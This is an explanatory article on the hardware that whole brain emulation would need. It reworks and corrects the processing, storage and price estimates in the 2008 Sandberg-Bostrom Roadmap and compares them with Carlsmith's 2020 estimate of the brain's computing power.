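# Computing power, memory and bandwidth needed for whole brain emulation

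## What a brain emulation must compute, store and move

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain's structure in fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model, and run the model on hardware powerful enough for it to behave in essentially the same way as the original. This remains theoretical for human brains. The usual starting point for discussing it is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute commonly known as the Roadmap. The report divides the task into scanning, interpreting the scan, and simulation.

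Simulation accounts for most of the computing requirements. According to the physical Church-Turing thesis, a general-purpose computer can in principle compute everything a brain does if all of it is physically computable. The thesis does not imply that anyone could build a computer large and fast enough.

### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that reproduces a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that reproduces, at some chosen level of description, the internal chain of cause and effect that produces those results. The term "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator runs software written for an old machine by imitating that machine's processor and memory, but not the electronics inside its chips.

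The distinction has a mathematical form. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I its input and O its output, with

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system simulates the first if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if it also has the same update rule, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. These definitions are too strict for any model of a brain, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference grows until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard: the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that its activity could have occurred in the original brain.

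*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses the same definitions and illustrates them with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

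Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of emulation. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly's brain and released a video of the model driving a virtual fly body. The work drew on the fly's connectome, a map of its neurons and their connections. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called it a first step and a work in progress. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* recounts that critics asked how the brain model could control the body when it seemed to lack any counterpart of a spinal cord. Two weeks after the announcement, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team attached a network based on a nematode worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained it until it could move the fly, according to The Transmitter's *digital sphinx raises questions about connectome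 models*. A fly is not wired like a worm, so the movements could not show that the model worked internally like a fly.

A computer that only had to match a brain's abilities might need much less computing power than one that had to copy its workings. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities.

### Neurons, synapses and compartments

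A neuron is a cell that receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals out along another fibre, the axon. Charged atoms (ions) pass through channels in its outer membrane and maintain a voltage across it. When incoming signals raise that voltage enough, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down the axon. At a synapse, the junction with another neuron, the spike usually releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage. The size of that effect is the strength of the synapse.

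Sandberg and Bostrom use order-of-magnitude figures for the human brain of 10^11 neurons with about 10^4 synapses each, which makes 10^15 synapses. Because synapses outnumber neurons ten thousand to one, small decisions about how to model a synapse have a large effect on the total requirements.

An emulation must let synaptic strengths change, because long-term memory depends on it. Without such change, the emulation would be confused and unable to form new memories. The quantities that a model must store and update are its state variables. The simplest learning rules need one per synapse, its current strength. Many synapses also weaken or strengthen briefly after repeated use, and modeling this usually adds one to three more variables. Some models of the chemistry behind learning track more than thirty substances. Sandberg and Bostrom judge that a handful of variables probably covers most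 of what experimenters have observed, but they leave open whether the full chemistry matters.

Models of the neuron itself differ just as much. An integrate-and-fire model adds up incoming signals, fires when the sum crosses a threshold, and resets. A Hodgkin-Huxley model, named after the two physiologists who published it in 1952, calculates the currents through the different ion channels and derives the spike from them. The computation each model needs can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as adding or multiplying numbers with a decimal point. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich estimated, in figures that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, that simulating one millisecond of a neuron's activity takes about 5 FLOP with an integrate-and-fire model and 1,200 with a Hodgkin-Huxley model.

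Both figures are for a neuron modelled as a single point. Voltage varies across a real neuron, so modellers divide it into compartments small enough to have roughly one voltage each. A common guideline is to make each compartment a tenth to a twentieth as long as the distance over which a voltage fades to about a third of its value, so that neighbouring compartments differ in voltage by about 5 per cent. Compartments can be 100 micrometres or longer along a plain stretch of fibre, but shrink to 10 micrometres or less where dendrites branch heavily. A detailed model therefore has about as many compartments as synapses, so the figure of 10^15 can be used for both.

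### The eleven levels

Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels of emulation to describe how much of this biology a model might contain. They adapted it from one that John Fiala introduced at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. From level 4 onward, each level keeps what the previous one had and adds to it.

1. Computational module: mental functions as high-level information processing, in the manner of classic AI programs.
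2. Brain region connectivity: brain areas as functional modules, joined by the wiring typical of the species.
3. Analog network population model: populations of neurons and their connections, with activity averaged over time.
4. Spiking neural network: spikes, the firing properties of neurons, and the changing states of synapses.
5. Electrophysiology: ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages, compartment by compartment.
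6. Metabolome: concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites, the small molecules of the cell's chemistry.
7. Proteome: concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is.
8. States of protein complexes: the ways in which proteins join into larger assemblies.
9. Distribution of complexes: where those assemblies sit, and the internal geometry of the cell.
10. Stochastic behaviour of single molecules: the positions and random behaviour of individual molecules.
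11. Quantum: quantum interactions within and between molecules.

A model near the top of the list needs relatively little computing, but its builders must understand what each part of the brain does. Near the bottom, the physics is well understood, and the obstacle is the number of parts to simulate. The choice of level affects the estimates more than any other input, with the Roadmap's processing figures ranging from 10^15 to 10^43 operations per second across the levels.

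### Scale separation

Emulating a brain at any level coarser than atoms requires an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that processes on a small or fast scale affect the larger scale only in ways that a summary can capture. Their example from physics is a laser, whose light can be predicted from equations for how whole patterns of light grow and decay, without following each atom. Similarly, one can predict what a computer program will do from its bits alone, without modeling the currents in the circuits. Scale separation fails in turbulent fluids, where small eddies keep altering large ones and no coarse description suffices.

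In the brain, such a cut-off might lie at the synapse, if a simple rule for signals and strengths can stand in for the chemistry. It might also lie lower, between concentrations of molecules and the molecules themselves. If no cut-off exists, whole brain emulation fails. Processes at smaller scales than the model includes would keep affecting what happens next, so the model could not be a one-to-one copy of the brain's causal workings, though it might still be a useful simulation of some particular phenomenon. If the only cut-off were at the level of atoms, emulation would be possible in principle, but the computing required would make it impractical.

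Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. This is evidence against models that average over whole populations, but it reveals little about how much detail is needed inside each neuron. Part of the case for going beyond level 4 is that signals interact in dendrites in ways that let parts of one neuron act like small networks, which a point model leaves out. However, a review that Sandberg and Bostrom cite found that models with only a few compartments can achieve most of the computations with known biological relevance. It is also unclear how much chemical detail is needed. About 200 chemical species take part in changing synaptic strength, but many of them may be redundant ways of carrying out a few core functions.

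The Roadmap's choice of levels also drew on expert opinion. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop on 26 and 27 May 2007, the consensus appeared to be that emulation would require levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about higher-level models, which have lower numbers. Two others thought that elements of level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first, though a mature emulation could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and that capturing all the computation done by ion channels and cell chemistry would probably take level 6 or finer.

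This is weak support for a choice that changes the answer by many orders of magnitude. Sandberg and Bostrom name thirteen participants and give no count of the votes. The Future of Humanity Institute invited the experts to discuss what would make emulation feasible, so their views may not match those of neuroscientists in general. Some participants were not brain scientists, including the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Toby Ord.

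A much larger survey has not settled the matter. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* and found that 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular or subcellular detail. This seems to support level 4 or 5, but when asked what one would have to measure in a preserved brain to recover a memory, a majority of respondents included the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, and respondents did not agree on the critical scale. Of the neuroscientists the survey reached, only 12.1 per cent of the memory specialists and 7.3 per cent of the others replied. The questions also concerned how brains store memories, which bears more directly on what a scan must record than on what a computer must update from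 moment to moment.

Zanichelli and colleagues write that how much biological detail an emulation needs is still a "central, unresolved question", which makes hardware requirements "radically uncertain". They propose to answer it with experiments on worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies, in which researchers can hope to collect structural, molecular and activity data from the same animal. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested a related test, in which researchers would build the most detailed model possible of a small system, then simplify it step by step until its behaviour noticeably changed.

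### Processing, memory and bandwidth

Running a brain emulation at a chosen level of detail requires enough processing speed, memory capacity and bandwidth. Processing speed is the number of floating-point operations a computer performs each second, written FLOP/s. Memory capacity is the number of bytes needed to hold the model and its current state. Bandwidth is the rate at which data must move, either between a processor and its memory (memory bandwidth) or between processors (interconnect bandwidth).

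Two multiplications give the first two quantities:

processing = entities × operations per update × updates per second

storage = entities × bytes per entity

The entities are the units of the chosen level, such as synapses, compartments or molecules. The number of updates per second depends on the fastest process the model must simulate. Some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on the order in which spikes arrive, with a precision finer than 5 milliseconds, and Sandberg and Bostrom think it prudent to resolve time to about a millisecond or less. Ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond, so a model that simulates them needs about 10,000 updates per second.

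Take a toy network of 1,000 neurons, each receiving 100 synapses, so that there are 100,000 synapses in all. Suppose that updating a synapse takes 10 operations and that the model advances in steps of one millisecond. The synapses then require

100,000 × 10 × 1,000 = 10^9 FLOP/s.

The neurons, at 5 operations per update, add 1,000 × 5 × 1,000 = 5 million FLOP/s, or half a per cent. If each synapse takes 8 bytes, four to identify the neuron it connects to and four for state variables, the synapses need 100,000 × 8 = 800,000 bytes of storage. The neurons add only a few thousand more.

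Shortening the time step to a tenth of a millisecond would multiply the processing by ten without changing the storage. A slower computer could still run the network, but not in real time. At 10^8 FLOP/s, it would need about ten seconds to simulate each second of activity, a slowdown factor of 10. It would still need to store all 800,000 bytes.

Bandwidth depends on how programmers arrange the model on the machine, so neither formula gives it. If the processor reads every synapse from memory at every step, the toy network moves 800 million bytes per second. If two processors each simulate part of the network and exchange only the identities of neurons that have fired, the traffic between them is 4,000 bytes per second, assuming every neuron fires once a second and each message takes 4 bytes.

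These figures are for a time-driven simulation, which updates every neuron and synapse at each fixed time-step. An event-driven simulation keeps a queue of upcoming spikes and updates only what each spike affects. If each neuron spiked once per second, the toy network would need 100,000 synaptic updates a second instead of 100 million, plus the computation needed to manage the queue.

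## The 2008 Roadmap's processing and storage figures, level by level

Sandberg and Bostrom apply these two multiplications to their eleven levels, with one table for storage and another for processing. They print question marks for level 1, for processing at level 2, and for the totals at level 11, where the model would run on quantum bits. The table below combines the remaining figures. Its last column is recalculated from the printed inputs and does not appear in the Roadmap.

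| Level | Entities | Bytes each | Storage (TB) | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s as printed | FLOP/s recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Brain regions | 10^7 connections | 3 | 3×10^-5 | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 3. Populations | 10^13 connections | 5 | 50 | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| 4. Spiking network | 10^15 synapses | 8 | 8,000 | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 10^19 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments, 10 state variables each | 1 per variable | 10,000 | 10^3 per millisecond | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10^21 |
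| 6. Metabolome | 10^18 concentrations | 1 | 10^6 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteome | 10^19 concentrations | 1 | 10^7 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 8. Protein complexes | 10^20 states | 1 | 10^8 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 9. Their distribution | 10^21 states | 1 | 10^9 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^30 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 31 | 3.1×10^14 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 10^43 |

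These figures cover only the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a simulated body would need roughly another 10^14 FLOP/s and a convincing environment several times that. Both are small compared with the requirements of level 4 and the more detailed levels.

### Level 4: spiking neurons

For level 4, the table gives 10^18 FLOP/s, but its inputs of 10^15 synapses, 10 operations per synapse and 1,000 steps per second multiply to 10^19. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, notes in an endnote that 10^18 seems inconsistent with the method behind the rest of the table. Either a 10-millisecond step or a single operation per synapse would give 10^18, but the table lists neither. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a summary page from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, repeats the 10^18 figure without correction.

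As in the toy network, the neurons add almost nothing to the processing requirement. Izhikevich's neuron model takes 13 operations per millisecond, so 10^11 neurons need about 1.3×10^15 FLOP/s, roughly 0.01% of what the synapses need.

A larger uncertainty is whether every synapse needs updating at every step. Sandberg and Bostrom take a cost formula from a 2007 review of neural simulators, in which a time-driven program performs

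c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p

operations per second. Here N is the number of neurons, dt the time-step, F the average firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron, while c_U is the cost of updating one neuron and c_P the cost of passing one spike through one synapse. In this formula the program does synaptic work only when a spike arrives. With 10^11 neurons, 10^4 synapses each, one spike per second, steps of a millisecond, 13 operations per neuron and 10 per spike, it comes to about 1.1×10^16 FLOP/s. That is roughly a thousandth of the recalculated table entry. The saving depends on being able to work out a synapse's state from the time since its last spike, which is easy for simple models of fading and recovery and harder when the synapse responds continuously to the voltage or calcium around it.

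The storage entry has a smaller fault. It uses the toy network's 8 bytes per synapse, four for the address and four for state. Four bytes can distinguish only 2^32 targets, about 4.3×10^9, too few for 10^11 neurons. Numbering them all takes 37 bits, so a whole-byte format needs five bytes, and the total rises from 8,000 to 9,000 TB. The two coarser levels have the same problem, since two bytes cannot number 10^5 regions and three cannot number 10^8 populations. Adding one byte per connection fixes each entry and barely changes the result.

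How much a synapse needs to remember is less certain. The evidence that Sandberg and Bostrom collect ranges from a quarter of a bit to 5 bits:

- Theoretical models of associative memory, in which a network recalls a whole pattern from a part of it, store slightly under 1 bit per synapse. Extending the synapses' dynamics to store sequences does not raise this capacity.
- Arguments from the geometry of nerve fibres, and from the number of ways they could connect, suggest 3 to 5 bits.
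- Models fitted to Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, suggest that these can reach 0.25 bits.

The whole brain's synapses would hold 625 TB at 5 bits each, or about 31 TB at a quarter of a bit each. Both figures are far below the 5,000 TB needed for the addresses, so most of the storage at this level would record which neuron connects to which. However, these estimates cover only the learned information a synapse can retain, and a running model must also track the brief changes in strength that follow repeated use. The table's four bytes of state are therefore a reasonable allowance, though they are several times the highest estimate of capacity.

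### Level 5: ion channels and compartments

Between levels 4 and 5, the printed processing figure rises ten-thousandfold, while storage rises by only a quarter. Both levels have 10^15 units, but a synapse at level 4 takes 8 bytes and a compartment at level 5 takes 10. Processing also depends on how much arithmetic each unit needs and how often. Adding ion channels raises the printed operation count from 10 to 1,000 and the number of steps per second from 1,000 to 10,000. Together, these changes account for a factor of 1,000, and the slip at level 4 accounts for the other factor of ten.

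Part of the rise looks like double counting. Sandberg and Bostrom label the 1,000 operations "per ms per compartment", which fits Izhikevich's count of 1,200 operations to simulate one millisecond of a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. A count per millisecond already includes every step the program takes within that millisecond. But they multiply it by 10,000 steps per second, rather than 1,000 milliseconds per second, to get the printed 10^22. If the label is taken literally, the result is 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^3 = 10^21 FLOP/s. With both rows corrected, level 5 needs a hundred times the processing of level 4.

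The last row of the Roadmap's appendix of earlier brain estimates supports the lower figure once its errors are corrected. It describes 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each, running the Hodgkin-Huxley equations at 1,200 operations, and lists a total of 1.2×10^18 FLOPS. That total is actually the number of operations per millisecond, which makes 1.2×10^21 per second. The row also gives each compartment 4 variables and 10 parameters at one byte each, and lists a memory requirement of 1.12×10^28 bits. Fourteen bytes for each of 10^15 compartments is 1.4×10^16 bytes, or 1.12×10^17 bits, so the printed exponent is too high by 11. The printed figure would mean that a model of ion channels needs more memory than the table's model of every molecule in the brain.

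The storage figure for level 5 is probably too low. Sandberg and Bostrom write that each compartment must hold a list of its neighbours and its local parameters as well as its variables, but ten bytes per compartment leave room only for the variables. Level 5 is also supposed to keep everything from level 4, which would add nine bytes per synapse and bring the total to 19,000 TB. One byte per variable allows only 256 values, so a voltage with a range of 128 millivolts could change only in half-millivolt steps, and at 10,000 updates a second many changes would be smaller than that. In the common 32-bit format, the ten variables alone would take 40,000 TB.

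Simpler neuron models may reduce the processing needed. Izhikevich scored neuron models by how many features of real firing they could reproduce. Integrate-and-fire reproduced 3 features and Hodgkin-Huxley 19, while his own two-variable model reproduced 21 with only 13 operations per millisecond. He derived it from the Hodgkin-Huxley equations by keeping the geometry of their behaviour and discarding the separate ion currents. If something similar worked for every compartment, level 5 would need about 1.3×10^19 FLOP/s, close to the corrected level 4. But his counts leave out the effects of dendrites and synapses, and his model's variables no longer correspond to anything physical in the membrane. Sandberg and Bostrom think such a reduction may be possible if the internal biophysics does not matter for properties such as the exact timing of spikes.

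### Levels 6 to 10

The Roadmap's multiplication is correct from level 6 onward, but its inputs are rougher. It assumes 10^15 compartments at level 5 and 10^16 at levels 6 to 9, without explaining the increase. The larger number equals the total number of state variables at level 5, so it may have been copied into the later rows by mistake. If so, the storage and processing figures for levels 6 to 9 are both ten times too high. The Roadmap also assumes 1,000 operations for each concentration or state at levels 6 to 9, whereas at level 5 it assumes 1,000 for a whole compartment with ten variables.

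Other inputs could be too high or too low. The level 7 model updates every protein concentration 10,000 times a second, which may be more often than necessary, since Sandberg and Bostrom observe that gene expression changes over minutes to hours and could be simulated in much longer steps. Their allowance of 1,000 proteins and metabolites per compartment may be too small, since their own upper limit for the protein types directly involved in neural signalling is about 35,000. Level 10 tracks each molecule's position and velocity in steps of 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, which accounts for 15 of the 43 orders of magnitude in its processing figure.

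If chemicals or electric fields in the space between cells matter, a model may have to divide the whole brain into a grid of small cubes. Sandberg and Bostrom give 1.4×10^18 as the number of cubes with 10-micrometre sides, but a 1.4-litre brain contains only 1.4×10^12 cubes of that size. Their figure would be correct for cubes a hundred times narrower. A 10-micrometre grid would therefore have far fewer cubes than the neuron model has compartments.

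The raw scan could need much more storage than the finished model. Sandberg and Bostrom list a compressed electron-microscope map of the whole brain at 10^9 TB, 100,000 times their level 5 storage. They expect image processing to convert the images into traced structures, partly to avoid storing so much data.

### The price forecasts and how they fared

Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough hardware for each level. From past prices, they calculated that memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years. Processing per dollar grew tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for commodity computers.

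| Level | Memory | Processing, supercomputer trend | Processing, commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | already affordable | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | 2019 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | 2019 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | 2029 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 10 | 2069 | 2111 | 2201 |

They concluded that if level 5 is detailed enough, human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century.

The supercomputer dates do not match their stated budget. The formula behind them is

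millions of FLOP/s per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7),

where t is the year. In 2008, $1 million therefore bought about 10^13 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^18 takes five more tenfold improvements, or 18.5 years, which points to 2026. The printed 2019 is what the formula gives for $100 million, roughly the price of Roadrunner, the Los Alamos machine that Sandberg and Bostrom used to calibrate it. Likewise, $1 million would buy the printed level 5 figure in 2041, and $100 million in 2033. The commodity dates do fit a budget of $1 million.

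Processing prices came close to the forecast for $100 million, but only at low numerical precision. In 2020, Carlsmith put Nvidia's V100 processor at about 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000. At that price, 10^18 FLOP/s cost $100 million, counting the chips alone. The V100 reaches this speed when multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers, and it is several times slower in 32-bit arithmetic. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, at which 10^18 FLOP/s cost far more. Carlsmith lists Japan's Fugaku at about 4×10^17 FLOP/s for about $1 billion, including development, which works out to $2.5 billion for 10^18. The corrected figure of 10^19 would cost ten times as much in each case. For $1 million to buy even the printed 10^18 in 2026, as the formula predicts, a $10,000 processor would have to deliver 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundred times the V100's speed.

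Precision matters because an emulation adds up many tiny changes. In the standard 16-bit format, neighbouring values around 65 are about 0.06 apart, so a membrane voltage of 65 millivolts that should drift by 0.02 millivolts per step would round back to 65 every time. Programmers can work around this by storing differences or keeping some variables in a longer format, but a 16-bit speed rating still overstates how fast a chip would run such a model.

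The memory forecast was far too optimistic. Buying 8,000 TB for $1 million requires a price of 12.5 cents per gigabyte. According to DigiPen's *Cost Comparisons*, a price log from a US technology college, main memory cost about $20 to $26 per gigabyte during 2008 and still cost $5.30 in May 2019. At the 2019 price, the memory for Level 4 would have cost $42 million. Memory for a mouse brain, which has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human brain, would have cost about $42,000.

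The long-run fall in memory prices slowed soon after Sandberg and Bostrom measured it. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* uses a later version of the same price records and finds a tenfold fall every 5.1 years from 1957 to 2018. But from 2010 onward, prices fell by only 15 per cent a year, and at that rate a tenfold fall takes 14 years. In a second dataset, a tenfold fall takes 18.5 years at the recent rate.

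Since then, demand from AI companies has pushed prices back up. In August 2026, the lowest price Tom's Hardware (2026) found for 32 GB of current-generation memory was $379, or about $12 per gigabyte. Notebookcheck (2026) reported a contract price of $25 for a one-gigabyte chip of the previous generation. At these prices, memory for the level 4 model would cost between $95 million and $200 million, compared with $160 million to $208 million in 2008. TechSpot (2026) described memory prices as back at 2007 levels.

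Hard disks are far cheaper. At the DigiPen price of 12 cents per gigabyte for November 2008, 8,000 TB of disk cost just under $1 million. Disks could hold the model between runs, but they are too slow to supply its synapse data to a processor in real time.

### Treating the required level as unknown

All these dates depend on the chosen level. Sandberg's (2014) *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* instead drew the required level at random in each of 100,000 scenarios. It used a bell curve centred near detailed electrophysiology, following the workshop consensus, with a spread of one level. It based the processing requirement on the Roadmap's table, then drew a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future course for computing prices, and dates for success in scanning and in neuroscience. Emulation arrived once hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

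A quarter of the successful scenarios achieved emulation before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of them, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. In a fifth of all scenarios, computing power levelled off too soon and emulation never arrived.

The results depend heavily on how computing prices behave. Sandberg's main version fitted an S-shaped curve, assuming that progress eventually slows. With a different set of historical prices, the median moved only to 2059, but the share of scenarios that never succeeded rose from 20 to 51 per cent. With a plain exponential, which follows the slower long-run trend and never levels off, the median became 2115. Within the main version, the 90 per cent range for computing per dollar in 2100 spans 37 orders of magnitude. At the top of that range, one dollar buys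 about 3×10^52 instructions per second, while a physical limit that Sandberg cites allows roughly 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of computer. He describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses, useful for seeing the effects of different assumptions.

He left memory out because he thought it very likely that enough storage would be available many years before enough processing. Whether that holds at level 4 depends on the program. Updating every synapse at every step takes 10^19 FLOP/s, which would require about $1 billion of V100s at 2020 prices, while the memory would cost about $42 million at the 2019 price. If the program updates synapses only when spikes arrive, about $1 million of processors would be enough, and memory would be by far the larger expense.

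There may also be an error of units. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which he equates roughly with level 7. The Roadmap puts level 7 at 10^26 operations per second, which is 10^20 MIPS if one operation counts as one instruction. His dates are unaffected if only the label is wrong, but if the program compared operations with millions of instructions, it required a million times too much computing power and the hardware dates are much too late.

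## Estimates of the brain's computing power, from the Roadmap's appendix to Carlsmith's report

People had been estimating the brain's computing power for decades before the Roadmap, and Sandberg and Bostrom collect about a dozen of these estimates in an appendix. Twelve years later, Carlsmith reviewed the same literature and judged that 10^15 FLOP/s would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities, which is one ten-thousandth of the corrected figure for a level 4 emulation. Most of the gap comes from differences in how Carlsmith and the Roadmap count the computation done at a synapse.

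### Counts, retinas and energy

The most common approach multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron and by how often each synapse is active, then assigns an operation or a few bits to each activation. Sandberg and Bostrom list estimates of this kind by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Bostrom himself, Robert Freitas, Alan Dix, Malickas and Seitz. The last column of the table below gives the product of the printed inputs.

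| Estimate | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Events per second | Total as printed | Total recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas | 10^10 | 10^3 | 10 | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| Bostrom | 10^11 | 5×10^3 | 100, at 5 bits each | 10^17 | 2.5×10^17 |
| Kurzweil | 10^11 | 10^3 | 200 | 2×10^16 | 2×10^16 |
| Dix | 10^10 | 10^4 | 100 | 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Malickas | 10^11 | 10^2 to 10^4 | 100 to 1,000 | 10^15 to 10^18 | 10^15 to 10^18 |
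| Seitz | 5×10^10 to 2×10^11 | 2×10^4 | 40 | 2×10^12 | 4×10^16 to 1.6×10^17 |

The printed total for Seitz equals 50 billion neurons times 40 spikes, so it appears to omit the synapses. The arithmetic in the other estimates is correct, but their rough agreement is weak evidence. As Carlsmith points out, they differ mainly in synapse counts and firing rates, so if the shared method is wrong, none of them is a good guide. They also count different things, some bits and others "calculations".

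The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. About a million of its neurons, the ganglion cells, send the results to the brain. From his experience with robot vision, Moravec reckoned that detecting an edge or a movement takes about 100 calculations, and he assumed that each ganglion cell reports ten such detections a second:

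10^6 cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second.

He took the brain to be about 75,000 times heavier than the retina, rounded this up to 100,000, and got 10^14 calculations per second, or 10^8 MIPS. (The 1,000 MIPS that the appendix gives for a single neuron is the figure for the whole retina. A neuron's share would be about 1,000 instructions per second.) Ralph Merkle, who later attended the Oxford workshop, made a similar calculation and got between 10^12 and 10^14.

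Merkle's third approach was based on energy. He estimated how much energy a spike uses to travel a given distance and how many synapses it reaches on the way, then used these figures to estimate how many synaptic operations the brain's energy supply could support. His answer was 2×10^15 per second, within a range of 10^13 to 10^16.

A few authors applied the multiplying method to molecules, but the two reports attribute different estimates to them. The philosopher Paul Thagard counted proteins as processors. Sandberg and Bostrom put his estimate at 10^23 operations per second, and Carlsmith puts it at 10^21. Jack Tuszynski counted the states of microtubules (protein tubes inside cells). Sandberg and Bostrom put his estimate at 10^28, and Carlsmith puts it at 10^21.

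In the passage that Carlsmith quotes, Thagard multiplies a billion by 100 billion and gets 10^17 proteins, but the product is 10^20. Correcting the error would raise either total a thousandfold. For Tuszynski, the appendix lists 8×10^19 bits that switch on a scale of nanoseconds, or about 8×10^28 changes per second. This is much closer to the appendix's figure than to 10^21, which would require each bit to change only about a dozen times a second. Both estimates assume that each molecule does useful computing, which is disputed.

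### Carlsmith's question

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform, by any method, any cognitive task that a human brain can. His examples include writing code to solve a complex software problem within an hour, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, and earning a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, within six hours. He sets aside consciousness and personal identity, so a system could meet his standard without being an emulation.

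He was also looking for a sufficient amount of computing power, which may be well above the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge to find out how many are enough to build one, though a better design might need fewer.

### The mechanistic method

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer study, Carlsmith (2020) gives the most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the operations needed to model signalling between cells. A process inside a cell can affect performance only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out or simplify the rest.

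For synapses, the basic calculation is

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

The single FLOP adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The firing rate is far below the 10 to 1,000 events per second in the older estimates, mainly because the brain's energy is limited. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, have enough energy for about 0.16 spikes per second on average. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith then allows up to 100 FLOP per spike, which raises the top of the range to 10^17. This covers the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOP for the rise and fall of the current at a synapse, and leaves room for other complications.

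Carlsmith gives a similar range for computing whether a neuron fires. If each neuron takes one simple operation every 10 milliseconds, as in an artificial neural network, the whole brain needs 10^13 FLOP/s. Izhikevich's model needs about 10^15, and Hodgkin-Huxley equations for a neuron modelled as a single compartment need about 10^17. The Roadmap's level 5 applies the same equations to about 10,000 compartments per neuron, so its corrected figure is 10^21.

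Carlsmith regards learning as one of the largest uncertainties in the method. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the spikes on either side of it take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way of training artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run one. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse has several variables changing at different speeds, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. He concludes that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would probably cover learning too, and that learning might need much less, since many of the processes are slow.

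The brain also has signals that bypass ordinary synapses. Neurons release larger molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid, non-neuronal cells called glia respond to nearby activity, and some neurons pass current directly to each other. Carlsmith expects these signals to add little to the computation required, because most are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes. In one system, for example, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of the hormone oxytocin. Direct electrical connections are harder to dismiss, since a model may have to update them at every time-step. If neurons spike once per second and each time-step lasts a millisecond, these connections would have to be about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses to avoid dominating the computation.

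Carlsmith's overall range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Strictly, adding three budgets of that size would triple both ends of the range, but he thinks that much precision would be misleading for such rough numbers.

The method could also give an estimate that is far too high. Someone who did not understand Nvidia's V100 chip might count one operation per transistor per clock tick and get 2×10^10 × 10^9 = 2×10^19 operations per second, when the chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. Recordings suggest that the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, so tracking every neuron may likewise be unnecessary. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones. However, an emulation could not take full advantage of the lower numbers, because averaging over groups of neurons would turn it into a level 3 model.

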